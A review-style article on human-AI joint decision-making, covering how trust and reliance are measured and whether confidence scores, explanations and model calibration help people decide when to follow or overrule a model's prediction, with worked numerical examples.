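# Confidence scores, explanations and human knowledge in decisions shared between people and machine-learning models

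## Trust, reliance and how a shared decision is scored

In AI-assisted decision-making, a machine-learning model makes a prediction about a case and a person makes the final decision. Researchers have studied this in medical diagnosis, loan approval, assessments of whether an offender is likely to reoffend, and many lower-stakes tasks. Organisations keep a person in charge partly because somebody has to answer for the result. They also hope the person will improve the result, since a model is limited by its data and the person may know things about the case that the data leave out.

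That hope depends on the person following the model where it is likely to be right and overruling it where it is likely to be wrong. People often fail to do either, and researchers disagree about the remedy. Some would show the person the probability that each prediction is right, while others would explain how the model arrived at it. A more sceptical group thinks neither will help much unless the person knows something the model does not, and some would stop sharing decisions and assign each case to the person or the model. All of them appeal to experiments on the joint decision, meaning the final decision a person makes after receiving the model's output. Researchers have not fully settled what those experiments measure.

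### The usual experiment

The participant sees a case, such as a loan application, and gives an answer. The screen then shows the model's prediction, perhaps with further information about it, and the participant either keeps the first answer or changes it. The experimenter takes the cases from records that include the true outcome, so the first answer, the prediction and the joint decision can each be marked right or wrong. Psychologists call this setup a judge-advisor system, with the person as judge and the model as advisor. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and 20 of them asked for an answer before showing the prediction. Four, including some that tried both orders, showed the prediction alongside the case from the start.

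Without the participant's first answer, an experimenter cannot tell whether the prediction changed the participant's mind. Even with it, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, the experimenter cannot infer reliance when the first answer already matches the prediction, because the participant may have relied on the model or may never have looked at the prediction.

### Trust and reliance

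The standard account of how trust differs from reliance comes from research on autopilots, ships and factory controls, which Lee and See (2004) brought together in *Trust in automation*. They define trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of following a model's prediction, whatever the person feels about the model.

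Lee and See use a model from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein to explain how trust, an attitude, leads to reliance, a behaviour. Beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent the action. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence can also interfere. In one experiment they cite, people were more confident in themselves than in the automation, even though the automation's performance was derived from their own behaviour and was exactly as good.

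Reliance can also occur without trust. In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2023) observe that someone who lacks the background for a decision may follow a model because they have nothing better to go on. A person can also agree with a model without relying on it, by reaching the same answer independently.

Trusting automation too much or too little can do harm. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the equipment's potential benefit. Their advice to designers begins with "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

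Raising a person's trust in a model makes them follow it more often, whether it is right or wrong. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) give the example of telling people that a model has high overall accuracy, which may make them more willing to accept its predictions without helping them tell good ones from bad. They use "trust calibration" to mean trusting or relying on the model more when it is more likely to be right. Lee and See had divided this idea into calibration, which is how well a person's trust matches what the automation can do, and resolution, which is how finely that trust follows differences in capability. A person's overall level of trust can be about right even if it doesn't change with capability.

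### Confidence scores and local explanations

To calibrate a person's trust case by case, a designer has to give them some information about each prediction. One option is the confidence score, which is the probability the model assigns to its prediction. In a yes-or-no task, the score runs from 50% to 100%, because a model that assigned less than 50% to "yes" would predict "no".

A confidence score is useful only to the extent that it matches how often the model is right, which is called calibration. A well-calibrated model is right in 80% of the predictions it scores at 80%. Zhang and colleagues note that some models deviate substantially from this. Good calibration is not sufficient, because a model that is right in 80% of all cases and gives every prediction a score of 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help people identify the wrong predictions.

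A local explanation gives the reasons for one particular prediction. (A global explanation describes the logic of the model as a whole.) It is often a chart showing how much each input contributed. For a loan application, the chart might show that the applicant's income pushed the prediction towards repayment and that a missed payment last year pushed it the other way. This kind of chart does not give the chance that the prediction is right, so the person has to work that out from the reasons.

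### Counting right and wrong

The agreement rate is the share of all cases in which the joint decision matches the model's prediction. The switch rate is the share of cases in which the person adopted the model's prediction, counting only cases where their first answer differed from it. The switch rate is stricter because coincidental agreement cannot inflate it. Neither rate accounts for whether the prediction was right.

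Overreliance means following a wrong prediction, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Error recovery means rejecting a wrong prediction and giving the right answer instead. With yes-or-no questions, rejecting a wrong prediction is enough, but someone classifying birds can reject the model's wrong species and choose another wrong one.

An example with invented figures shows how far these measures can diverge. In 100 yes-or-no cases, the model is right in 80. User A accepts 68 of the right predictions and 17 of the wrong ones. User B accepts all 80 right predictions and 5 wrong ones. Both users agree with the model 85 times. But A overturns 12 right predictions and 3 wrong ones, and so is right in 68 + 3 = 71 cases. B overturns 15 predictions, all of them wrong, and so is right in 80 + 15 = 95.

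Calculating the switch rate requires users' first answers, so suppose that each user initially got 65 cases right. The user and the model were both right in 50 cases, only the user was right in 15, only the model in 30, and neither in 5. Suppose also that users never abandon an answer that matches the model's prediction. Each user then initially disagrees with the model in 45 cases and switches in 30 of them.

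| Measure (invented figures) | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 85 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Switch rate | 30 of 45 | 30 of 45 |
| Overreliance | 17 of 20 wrong predictions | 5 of 20 |
| Underreliance | 12 of 80 right predictions | 0 of 80 |
| Error recovery | 3 of 20 wrong predictions | 15 of 20 |
| Right joint decisions | 71 of 100 | 95 of 100 |

User A accepted 85% of the right predictions and 85% of the wrong ones, which is what accepting 85% of predictions at random would produce on average. That overall rate looks sensible for a model that is right 80% of the time, but calibrated trust requires accepting right predictions more often than wrong ones. Agreement alone therefore cannot measure calibrated trust, and in this example switching cannot either.

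This is because, in a yes-or-no task, the number of right joint decisions equals the number the model gets right alone, plus the wrong predictions people overturn, minus the right ones they overturn. That gives 80 + 3 − 12 = 71 for A and 80 + 15 − 0 = 95 for B. An agreement rate of 85% fixes the number of overturned predictions at 15, but not which ones, so the number of right decisions can be anywhere from 65 to 95. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which a model is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time. Their accuracy can then be as low as 33.3% or as high as 100%.

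If greater trust led A to follow every prediction, A would make 80 right decisions instead of 71, the same number as the model. A person can do better than the model only by overturning more wrong predictions than right ones.

Success can mean augmentation or complementarity. Augmentation means that the person with the model does better than the person alone. A achieves this, scoring 71 with the model and 65 alone. Complementarity means that the person with the model does better than either the person or the model alone. B achieves this with a score of 95, but A does not, because the model alone scores 80. A study that finds people improved with a model's help has shown augmentation, but those people may still have done worse than the model alone.

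An experiment with human participants in *Beyond Recommender* (2024) shows the problem. The model acted as a Recommender, which gave its recommendation directly, or as an Analyzer or Devil's Advocate, which supported the decision less directly. Agreement and switching were highest with the Recommender whether the model performed well or badly, so judging the roles by agreement would have favored the Recommender in both cases. The Recommender reduced underreliance but increased overreliance, and the Devil's Advocate did the opposite. Only the Analyzer reduced both errors, and it did so when the model performed poorly.

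All of these scores depend on hindsight. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, describe the ideal as following advice if and only if it is correct. That is a fair rule for marking decisions afterwards, but a person making a decision can judge only what is likely to be correct. Someone who sensibly follows predictions with a 90% chance of being right will still be scored as overreliant in one case out of ten. Some researchers therefore compare people with an ideally rational user of the same information instead.

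### How inconsistently studies measure it

Researchers disagree about which of these numbers measure trust. Zhang and colleagues used the switch and agreement rates to measure it, because people's reports of their own trust may not reliably reflect what they do. Papantonis and Belle object that both rates measure reliance, and that the field already has questionnaires for measuring trust. By the definitions above, they are right. But questionnaires have a weakness too, because users can report high trust in a system that merely agrees with them, as Raees and Papangelis note.

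Reliance has competing measures. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two ratios that use the person's first answer. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched, out of those where the first answer was wrong and the prediction was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept that answer, out of those where it was right and the prediction was wrong. In the invented example, A scores 18 of 30 on the first ratio and 3 of 15 on the second, and B has full marks on both.

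Raees and Papangelis group their 22 studies by the view of reliance each one takes. Ten take what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which compares the model's prediction with the person's final decision and ignores the person's first answer. Another ten use the ratios of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two follow Federico Cabitza and colleagues, who ask whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the person's decision.

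These views can classify the same behaviour differently. In the five cases that user B got wrong, both B and the model were mistaken from the start. On the traditional view these cases are overreliance, at a rate of 5 in 20. The ratios of Schemmer and colleagues exclude them, so B gets full marks despite the five errors. In the Cabitza scheme they are "detrimental reliance". That scheme also has a category of "beneficial over-reliance" for a person who drops a wrong answer in favour of a right prediction, an act that is simply correct under the other two views.

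Even within the review, "overreliance" has two meanings. The text defines it as accepting incorrect advice, which gives user A a rate of 17 in 20, or 85%. The formula in the appendix counts only correct first answers that the person changed to wrong ones and divides by all initial disagreements, which gives A a rate of 12 in 45, or 27%. Overreliance figures from two studies may not be comparable if their denominators differ.

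Studies also differ in what they report. Sixteen of the 22 gave the accuracy of final decisions and 13 gave overreliance, but only eight gave underreliance. A design that makes people reject the model more often will tend to reduce overreliance even if it doesn't improve their judgement, and only a measure of underreliance would show that they were also rejecting more correct advice. Reporting probably varies even more in the wider literature, since Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured reliance only through figures such as accuracy, agreement or switching.

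The participants and models also vary across studies. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited crowd workers or other lay participants, and seven used a simulated model instead of a working one. Most of the measures also require a fixed right answer and a simple choice between accepting and rejecting the model's output. The output of generative models often has no fixed right answer, and Raees and Papangelis found hardly any research on how to score reliance on these models.

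## The 2020 income-prediction experiments

Zhang and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether better-calibrated trust leads to better joint decisions. In the first, confidence scores improved calibration but did not change accuracy. The researchers attributed this to participants being less accurate than the model and tending to struggle with the same cases. The second experiment tested local explanations, which did not even improve calibration.

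### How the first experiment worked

Participants guessed whether people in US census records earned more than $50,000 a year. Each record listed eight attributes, including marital status, and showed a "chance" figure next to each value, which was the percentage of people with that value who earned more than $50,000. Few people have practice at this kind of guess, so the chance figures substituted for experience. Participants also did 20 training trials before the 40 that counted, and their pay depended on their accuracy.

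The 72 participants were crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs online. Zhang and colleagues divided them into eight groups of nine, which differed in whether the screen showed the model's confidence score, whether it showed the model's prediction, and whether the model used all eight attributes or all except marital status. Participants answered each case themselves and then chose between their own answer and the model's.

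Half of the participants decided whether to keep a case or hand it to the model without seeing the model's prediction. They could not compare the prediction with their own answer, so they could rely only on how unsure they felt and, if their group was shown one, the confidence score.

Zhang and colleagues chose the 40 cases by taking eight from each of five confidence bands, from 50–60% up to 90–100%, rather than drawing them at random from the census records. The full model was right 84% of the time on the records as a whole, and a well-calibrated model with that accuracy must give mostly high confidence scores. A random draw would therefore have contained few low-confidence predictions, too few to show whether people trust them less.

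The even spread also reduced the model's advantage over participants. A well-calibrated model should be right about 75% of the time on eight cases from each band, and this one was. Zhang and colleagues wanted people and the model to perform comparably on their own, because someone far less accurate than the model can do little except follow it. But participants alone were right only about 65% of the time, so they had to gain about ten percentage points with the model's help just to match its accuracy.

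### Better calibration, same accuracy

Participants who saw confidence scores switched to the model's answer more often than those who did not (p = .035, meaning that if the scores had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3.5% of the time). This overall increase shows only that scores raise reliance, but the effect also depended on how confident the model was (p < .001). High scores made people more willing to switch and low scores did not, which is the pattern expected from calibrated trust.

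The same pattern appeared among the participants who delegated without seeing the model's answer. They must have relied on the confidence score, because they could not judge whether the answer looked plausible.

Joint accuracy did not improve. Zhang and colleagues gave two reasons: participants were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, including the lowest, and the cases that were hard for the model were mostly the ones that were hard for people too.

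Because of the accuracy gap, an average participant would have done best to take the model's answer every time, even in the lowest band, where a score of 55% can seem like a reason to trust your own judgement. In a yes-or-no task, exactly one of the two is right whenever the person and the model disagree, so if the model is more accurate than the person across a band of cases, it must also be right in most of their disagreements in that band. Trust calibration therefore does not settle how much to rely on the model at a given level of confidence, because that also depends on how likely the person is to be right.

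An example with invented figures shows how little good calibration can improve accuracy. Suppose there are 100 cases in each of the five bands, and people who see no scores switch to the model's prediction in half of the cases where they disagree with it.

- In the top band they disagree with the model 15 times, and the model is right in 13 of those cases. Seeing the scores raises their switch rate from 50% to 80%. If the extra switches fall evenly on right and wrong predictions, they gain 0.3 × (13 − 2) = 3.3 right answers.
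- In the bottom band they disagree 45 times, and the model is right in 24 of those cases. Seeing the scores lowers their switch rate from 50% to 30%, which costs them 0.2 × (24 − 21) = 0.6 right answers.

If nothing changes in the other three bands, the net gain is 2.7 right answers in 500, or about half a percentage point. Yet people now switch 80% of the time in the top band and 30% in the bottom one, which would look impressive on a chart of trust calibration. The gain is small because people rarely disagree with the model when its confidence score is high, and when the score is low, both are about equally likely to be right.

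Yunfeng Zhang, first author on the income experiments, found a similar result in a later project. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) gave people more time on cases where the model's confidence was low, so that they would be less inclined to stay with its first suggestion. The extra time helped them reject incorrect low-confidence predictions, but their overall performance was about the same as under the other ways of allocating time.

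### Did later experiments get the same result?

In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) used the same census task with larger groups of about 59 people. Their model was right 70% of the time. Participants who worked alone scored 72.1%, and those who saw the model's prediction and confidence scored 72.0%. The display made people agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong.

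Here the participants were slightly more accurate than the model, so the first half of the 2020 explanation cannot account for the missing gain. The second half might, because people did struggle where the model struggled. Unaided participants were right in about 80% of the cases that the model got right, and it follows from the overall figures that they were right in only a little over half of the cases that it got wrong. But by the same arithmetic, the person was right and the model wrong in about 16 of every 100 cases, and a user who could have identified those cases would have scored far above 72%.

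Ma and colleagues think people fail to pick out the cases where they are more likely than the model to be right because they misjudge their own chances. A confidence score gives only the model's chances, so the researchers estimated the person's as well. They inferred each participant's decision rules from 20 unaided answers, let the participant correct the rules, and checked how well those rules did on similar cases. They then tested three uses of the comparison between person and model: displaying it, using it to decide whether the person had to answer before seeing the model's recommendation, and using it to decide whether to show the recommendation at all. Joint accuracy was between 75.4% and 76.7%. Only one of the three designs beat the plain confidence display at p < .05, though the other two came close (p = .078 for both). If the gains are real, the census task did leave room for improvement,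 and the overlap between people's errors and the model's was only part of what limited the 2020 participants.

A more recent experiment found more benefit from showing confidence scores. For *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) recruited 272 people to judge whether Californians in a 2018 census survey earned more than $80,000. They chose cases in which the model was right 80% of the time and its wrong predictions were split evenly between suitably low and misleadingly high confidence. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who also saw the score were less likely to follow wrong predictions with low scores, but more likely to follow wrong predictions with high scores.

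| Experiment | Person alone | With prediction only | With prediction and confidence | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | about 65% | no gain from adding confidence | no gain over prediction only | 75% |
| Ma and colleagues | 72.1% | not tested | 72.0% | 70% |
| Behzad and colleagues | 78.0% | 79.0% | 82.5% | 80% |

The 82.5% accuracy appears to show complementarity because it exceeds the model's 80%, but Behzad and colleagues did not report a test of that difference. They tested each group's accuracy only against that of the unaided group, which they had recruited in a separate batch. They also did not report a test against the 79.0% accuracy of people who saw the prediction without a confidence score, the comparison that isolates the effect of confidence. Their participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, which may have taught them how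 far to believe the confidence scores.

Even so, the result raises a doubt about the 2020 finding. Zhang and colleagues had 36 people with confidence scores and 36 without. In the experiment by Behzad and colleagues, which also had 40 scored cases, accuracy typically varied by about nine percentage points between people in the same condition. If the 2020 participants varied as much, a simple comparison of 36 people with 36 would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about six points. More often than not, it would miss a gain of 3.5 points, which was the gap between the confidence and prediction-only groups in 2025. The 2020 experiment is therefore decent evidence against a large gain in accuracy but only weak evidence against a small one.

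### The explanation that nobody had tested

The idea that shared errors limit the benefit of confidence scores may have lasted better than the experiment justifies. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), for instance, cites the experiment as one in which people and the model mostly made errors on the same cases, so confidence scores could do little to improve the joint decision. It also describes this as an observation made after the experiment. Zhang and colleagues did not compare models whose errors overlapped more or less with people's, so they could not show that less overlap would have produced a gain.

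The experiments' design may well have created some of the overlap. The chance figures summarised the same kind of census data that the model had learned from, and participants had little other information. People who reason from a weaker version of the model's evidence will tend to find the same cases difficult as the model does. A loan officer who has met the applicant, or a doctor who has examined the patient, may have information the model lacks, so the census result does not show that the same overlap would occur with them.

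One version of the model was not given marital status, which participants could still see. This was the only attempt to give them knowledge that the model lacked. But removing marital status lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%, evidently because the other seven attributes provided most of the same information. A net loss of one point is less than half a case in 40, so even a participant who used marital status perfectly would have had very little to correct. In a fair test, the person would know something whose absence makes the model much less accurate.

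Later work by other researchers gives more direct evidence about overlap. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) compared several tasks and found that assistance helped less on book reviews, where the model's errors correlated most strongly with people's. This fits the explanation, though the tasks differed in other ways too. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), panels of three people and a language model judged items in areas such as deceptive alignment and bias. The panels' errors had a correlation of 0.41 with the model's, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. Two language models, Sonnet and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.60 with each other. People were therefore a more useful second opinion than another language model. The panels were right 62.5% of the time and the AI 65.3%. Someone who always knew whether to pick the panel's answer or the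 AI's would have been right 78–79% of the time, but nobody has that knowledge in practice, so this figure is an upper limit on what choosing between them could achieve.

Settling the question requires an experiment that varies the overlap while holding accuracy constant. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes such a design for predicting house prices. One model uses four features that people can readily interpret. The other uses those four and two more, so it should have more information that people lack, and noise added to its inputs lowers its accuracy to about the same level. *You Complete Me* reports online studies in which people identified objects with an assistant whose expertise ranged from completely overlapping with theirs to perfectly complementary. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*,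 Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) make overlap an explicit term in a formula for joint accuracy.

### The second experiment, on explanations

Zhang and colleagues then recruited nine new participants and showed them the model's prediction with a bar chart in place of a confidence score. The bars showed each attribute's Shapley value, one measure of its contribution to the prediction. The researchers compared these nine people with groups from the first experiment who had seen the prediction alone or with its confidence score.

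The bar charts did not calibrate trust. People shown them did not switch more readily when the model was more confident, as people shown confidence scores had. The charts did not make joint decisions more accurate either. One plausible reason is that the model's confidence is hard to read off a bar chart. A participant has to add up the bars by eye to see whether several long ones point the same way, which suggests a safe prediction, or the bars nearly cancel out, which suggests a doubtful one.

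Nine people per group are far too few to show that explanations have no effect. If their accuracy varied as much as in the experiment by Behzad and colleagues, the true difference between two groups of nine would have to be nearly 13 points for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The model was only ten points more accurate than unaided participants, so even an explanation that made every participant as accurate as the model could have failed to produce a significant result.

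The comparison was also less reliable than the one in the first experiment. In that experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomly decided which of the 72 participants saw a confidence score, but they recruited the explanation group later. Any difference in care or skill between the two sets of crowdworkers would be mixed up with the effect of the charts. The explanation group also had only nine people, so one or two careless ones could shift its average noticeably.

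Small samples were common in this field. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies of explanations published between 2012 and 2022. Of the 126 that were purely quantitative, 88.1% reported no power analysis, which is a calculation done before an experiment to find how many participants it needs. They warn that samples that are too small make false negatives more likely. The chart may therefore have had a benefit that a test with nine people missed.

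A later study, also small, gives some support to the finding that the charts failed. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), co-written by Q. Vera Liao, the second author of the 2020 experiments, reports on 26 people who talked through their decisions aloud. Half predicted incomes and half guessed people's professions from short biographies. Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the model's help, seeing feature-based explanations for half the cases and example-based explanations for the other half.

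For incomes, the feature explanation was a bar chart much like the one from 2020, although the researchers calculated the bars differently. Across the two tasks, feature explanations did not improve on people's unaided decisions, and they increased overreliance. The example explanations showed two similar cases from the model's training data, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each. These reduced overreliance, and the people who used them did better than either people or the model alone. Unlike the bar chart, the examples could let a participant see that the model had been wrong about someone very similar to the person in question.

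The size of that benefit is uncertain because Chen and colleagues had 26 participants, most of them experienced in machine learning, and deliberately included extra wrong predictions in the sample. The benefit is still a reason not to generalize too far from the second experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues tested one kind of explanation on people who had little knowledge of their own to check it against.

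## The case for showing confidence scores

Confidence scores did not make decisions more accurate in the 2020 income experiment, where participants were less accurate than the model even when the model was least confident. Scores should help more when people are more accurate than the model in some cases and less accurate in others.

### When to follow and when to overrule

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, work out how a person should choose between the two answers. Let *h* be the person's chance of being right in a given case, and *m* the model's chance of being right, given its confidence score. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible should:

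- follow the model if *m* > *h*
- keep their own answer if *m* < *h*.

If the model is well calibrated, *m* is the score. A person with a 70% chance of being right should follow a prediction scored at 80% and overrule one scored at 60%. If the scores run too high or too low, the rule still holds, but the person has to know how accurate the model is at each score.

Under this rule, joint accuracy is the average of max(*m*, *h*) over all cases. It cannot be lower than the accuracy of the person or the model alone, and it is higher than both if the person is more likely to be right in some cases and the model in others. In principle, then, showing a confidence score could be enough for complementarity.

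The rule treats all errors as equally bad. A doctor who would rather order an unnecessary test than miss a disease needs a different cutoff. The rule also relies on people knowing *h*, which they often misjudge.

### Why calibration is not enough

Even perfectly calibrated scores can't help anyone decide which predictions to follow if every score is the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person has a 70% chance of being right in every case and applies the rule perfectly. The table shows how they would do with three perfectly calibrated models.

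| Model (invented figures) | Confidence scores | Model alone | Joint decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% in every case | 75% | 75% |
| Second | 95% in half the cases, 55% in the rest | 75% | 82.5% |
| Third | 80% in every case | 80% | 80% |

The first two models are equally accurate, but with the second, the person can follow the 95% predictions and use their own judgement for the rest, which gives an accuracy of (95 + 70) ÷ 2 = 82.5%. That is also better than they could do with the third model, even though the third is more accurate than the second.

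Li and Steyvers call this ability to separate right predictions from wrong ones metacognitive sensitivity. They measure it with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores don't separate them at all, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. The second model has an AUC of about 0.77, while the other two have 0.5. Developers can often fix poor calibration after training by rescaling the scores, but this normally leaves the predictions in the same order and so the same AUC. They usually have to change the model or its training to improve separation.

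To test the theory, Li and Steyvers had 110 people watch three-second animations of coloured dots and name the most common colour. An AI assistant gave each person predictions and confidence scores, and the researchers varied its accuracy and AUC. They report that better separation improved people's decisions, and that a less accurate assistant could help more than a more accurate one if its scores separated the cases better.

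Separation doesn't help if the person struggles in the same cases as the model. Suppose the person still averaged 70% accuracy, but was right 85% of the time in the cases the second model scores at 95%, and only 55% of the time in the others. The person could then do no better than follow the model every time, and joint accuracy would fall from 82.5% to 75%.

### Fitting the score to the person's own confidence

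Even a calibrated score can mislead. It is accurate on average over all the cases with that score, but the model may be right much less often in the cases where the person has doubts. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that this can prevent people from making the best decisions if they do the obvious thing and trust higher scores more.

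Suppose a loan officer must predict whether each of 200 applicants will repay. A model gives half of them a 60% chance of repaying and the other half an 80% chance.

| Number who repay (invented figures) | Scored at 60% | Scored at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Officer leans towards "no" | 30 of 50 | 8 of 20 |
| Officer leans towards "yes" | 30 of 50 | 72 of 80 |
| All applicants | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

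The bottom row shows that the scores are perfectly calibrated. But among the applicants the officer doubts, those with the higher score repay less often. This could happen if the officer doubts a strong application only after noticing something serious that the data leave out. The best policy is therefore to overrule the model on doubted applicants scored at 80% but follow it on those scored at 60%, which gives 144 right decisions. An officer who trusts higher scores more would never arrive at this policy and can get at most 140 right, by predicting that everyone will repay.

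Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the missing property human alignment. Scores are aligned if the outcome never becomes less likely when the model's confidence, the person's confidence, or both increase. With aligned scores, some policy of trusting higher scores more is always the best available, and small departures from alignment make decisions only slightly worse.

Their remedy is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the scores separately for each level of the person's own confidence. In the example, the model would show 40% instead of 80% for the 20 strong applicants the officer doubts, and 90% for the 80 the officer favours. An officer who decided by whether the score was above 50% would then make all 144 right decisions.

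This has practical drawbacks. The system has to ask for the person's view before it can show a score, and its developers need enough past cases at every level of confidence. Officers may also count their doubts twice, because the new score already takes those doubts into account. An officer who sees 60% and marks it down again for the same doubts will wrongly reject some good applicants.

In their 2023 paper, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks to see how much alignment matters in practice. They found that people trusted higher scores more, whatever their own initial confidence. On all four tasks, people separated "yes" cases from "no" cases better with the model's help than alone. Assisted people outperformed the model only when identifying cities from photographs, the task with the best alignment. But the tasks also differed in other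 ways, and the two researchers advise caution.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports a follow-up experiment with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw the model's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. When their first guess was not the better bet, participants in the better-aligned groups switched to the better bet more often, by at least 15 percentage points.

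That gap probably exaggerates the benefit of alignment. The researchers varied alignment by changing which cards people saw, and in the worst-aligned group they skewed the cards towards the model's score, which gave people less chance of noticing when the score was off. In a cleaner comparison, with data from 302 of the participants, people saw equally skewed cards but the researchers adjusted the scores using multicalibration. The adjustment cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, and people made the better bet only about two percentage points more often. The evidence for that gain was strong when their first guess had been the better bet and weak otherwise.

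Alignment may also make a model easier to learn to use. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) consider a decision-maker who finds out the true answer after each case. With perfect alignment, the best policy is a single cutoff on the model's score for each level of the person's own confidence. Someone with four levels of confidence, using a model with 100 possible scores, has four cutoffs to learn. Without alignment, they might have to learn what to do for each of 400 combinations. The proofs are about learning algorithms, however, and people may learn differently.

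### What happens when the scores are wrong

The main objection to showing confidence scores is that many real models are badly calibrated. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on the effects of bad calibration, each with 126 people. Participants looked at a photograph of New York, Chicago or San Francisco, named the city, saw the model's answer and confidence score, and gave a final answer. The model was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

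In the first experiment, participants did ten practice tasks and then 30 more, without learning whether any of their answers were right. In the second, the researchers helped participants during the practice stage: they told them whether the model was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, marked each answer, and reported the model's overall accuracy at the end.

| Model's average score (accuracy 70%) | Gain in accuracy without help | Gain in accuracy with help |
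|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (well calibrated) | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Both kinds of miscalibration made the model's advice less valuable. Overconfidence raised overreliance from 28% to 41%, and underconfidence led people to reject more right answers. Only 26% of participants recognised the overconfidence unaided, and only 29% recognised the underconfidence.

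With help, about three-quarters recognised the problem, but their decisions did not improve significantly. Overreliance on the overconfident model fell to 32%, but people also rejected more of its right answers. They had come to doubt its predictions as well as its confidence scores, although the model was equally accurate in every group.

This only partly tested whether people can correct for miscalibration. The model's scores ran 10 points too high, so the ideal response was to subtract 10 points, but the warning did not include the size of the gap. Its example used a gap of 20 points, which may have encouraged people to overcorrect. It is safer for developers to recalibrate the scores before anyone sees them, which Li and colleagues consider the fundamental solution.

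The results for the well-calibrated model are encouraging, because people were right about 65% of the time on these photographs without help, and a gain of 11.9 points would have taken them to about 77%, well above the model's 70%. But every group saw scores, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the scores. The model was also "well calibrated" only in the sense that its average score matched its overall accuracy. Predictions scored at 80% were not necessarily right 80% of the time.

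Misleading scores can also do harm that continues after the scores become reliable. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues had people judge a simulated question-answering system's answers to 60 invented questions. For each question, participants saw the answer and a confidence score, decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned whether they were correct. One group saw reliable scores throughout. Another saw five wrong answers with high scores after the tenth question, then reliable scores for the remaining questions.

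The five bad scores lowered the average bet from about 7 cents to 5. People then earned about 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 for those who had seen only reliable scores. Earnings were slightly higher, at 4.2 cents, when the bad scores were low scores on right answers. In a further test that varied the number of bad scores, people who had seen five judged answers almost as well as the control group by the last 20 questions (90% correct against 92%), but still bet less (5.3 cents against 6.8). Distrust also spread between subjects. People bet less on both maths and trivia questions even when only one of the two had bad scores.

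Some of this caution was reasonable, since participants couldn't know that the bad scores were over. The reliable scores were also unusually informative. Any answer with a score above 55% was right and any answer below 45% was wrong, giving an AUC of about 0.96. After a run of bad scores from a typical model, people would have much weaker evidence that it had become reliable again.

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested how people use AI advice when its confidence scores carry almost no information. The 184 participants were given 20 logic puzzles with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Each piece of advice came with high, medium or low confidence. In eight puzzles, right advice had high confidence and wrong advice had low confidence. In seven this was reversed, and in the other five confidence was medium. People's accuracy rose by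 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles where confidence matched the advice and by only two on the seven where it was reversed.

Fregosi and colleagues call the first set calibrated and the second miscalibrated, but calibration is a property of many predictions taken together. Even a perfectly calibrated model will sometimes be wrong at 90% confidence. They varied whether confidence matched correctness in each case, which is closer to separation. Across both sets, the high and low labels were barely informative, since they matched the correctness of the advice in only eight of the 15 puzzles, but people still followed them. A designer should not expect the same 20-point gain from calibrating a real model, partly because the two sets also contained different puzzles.

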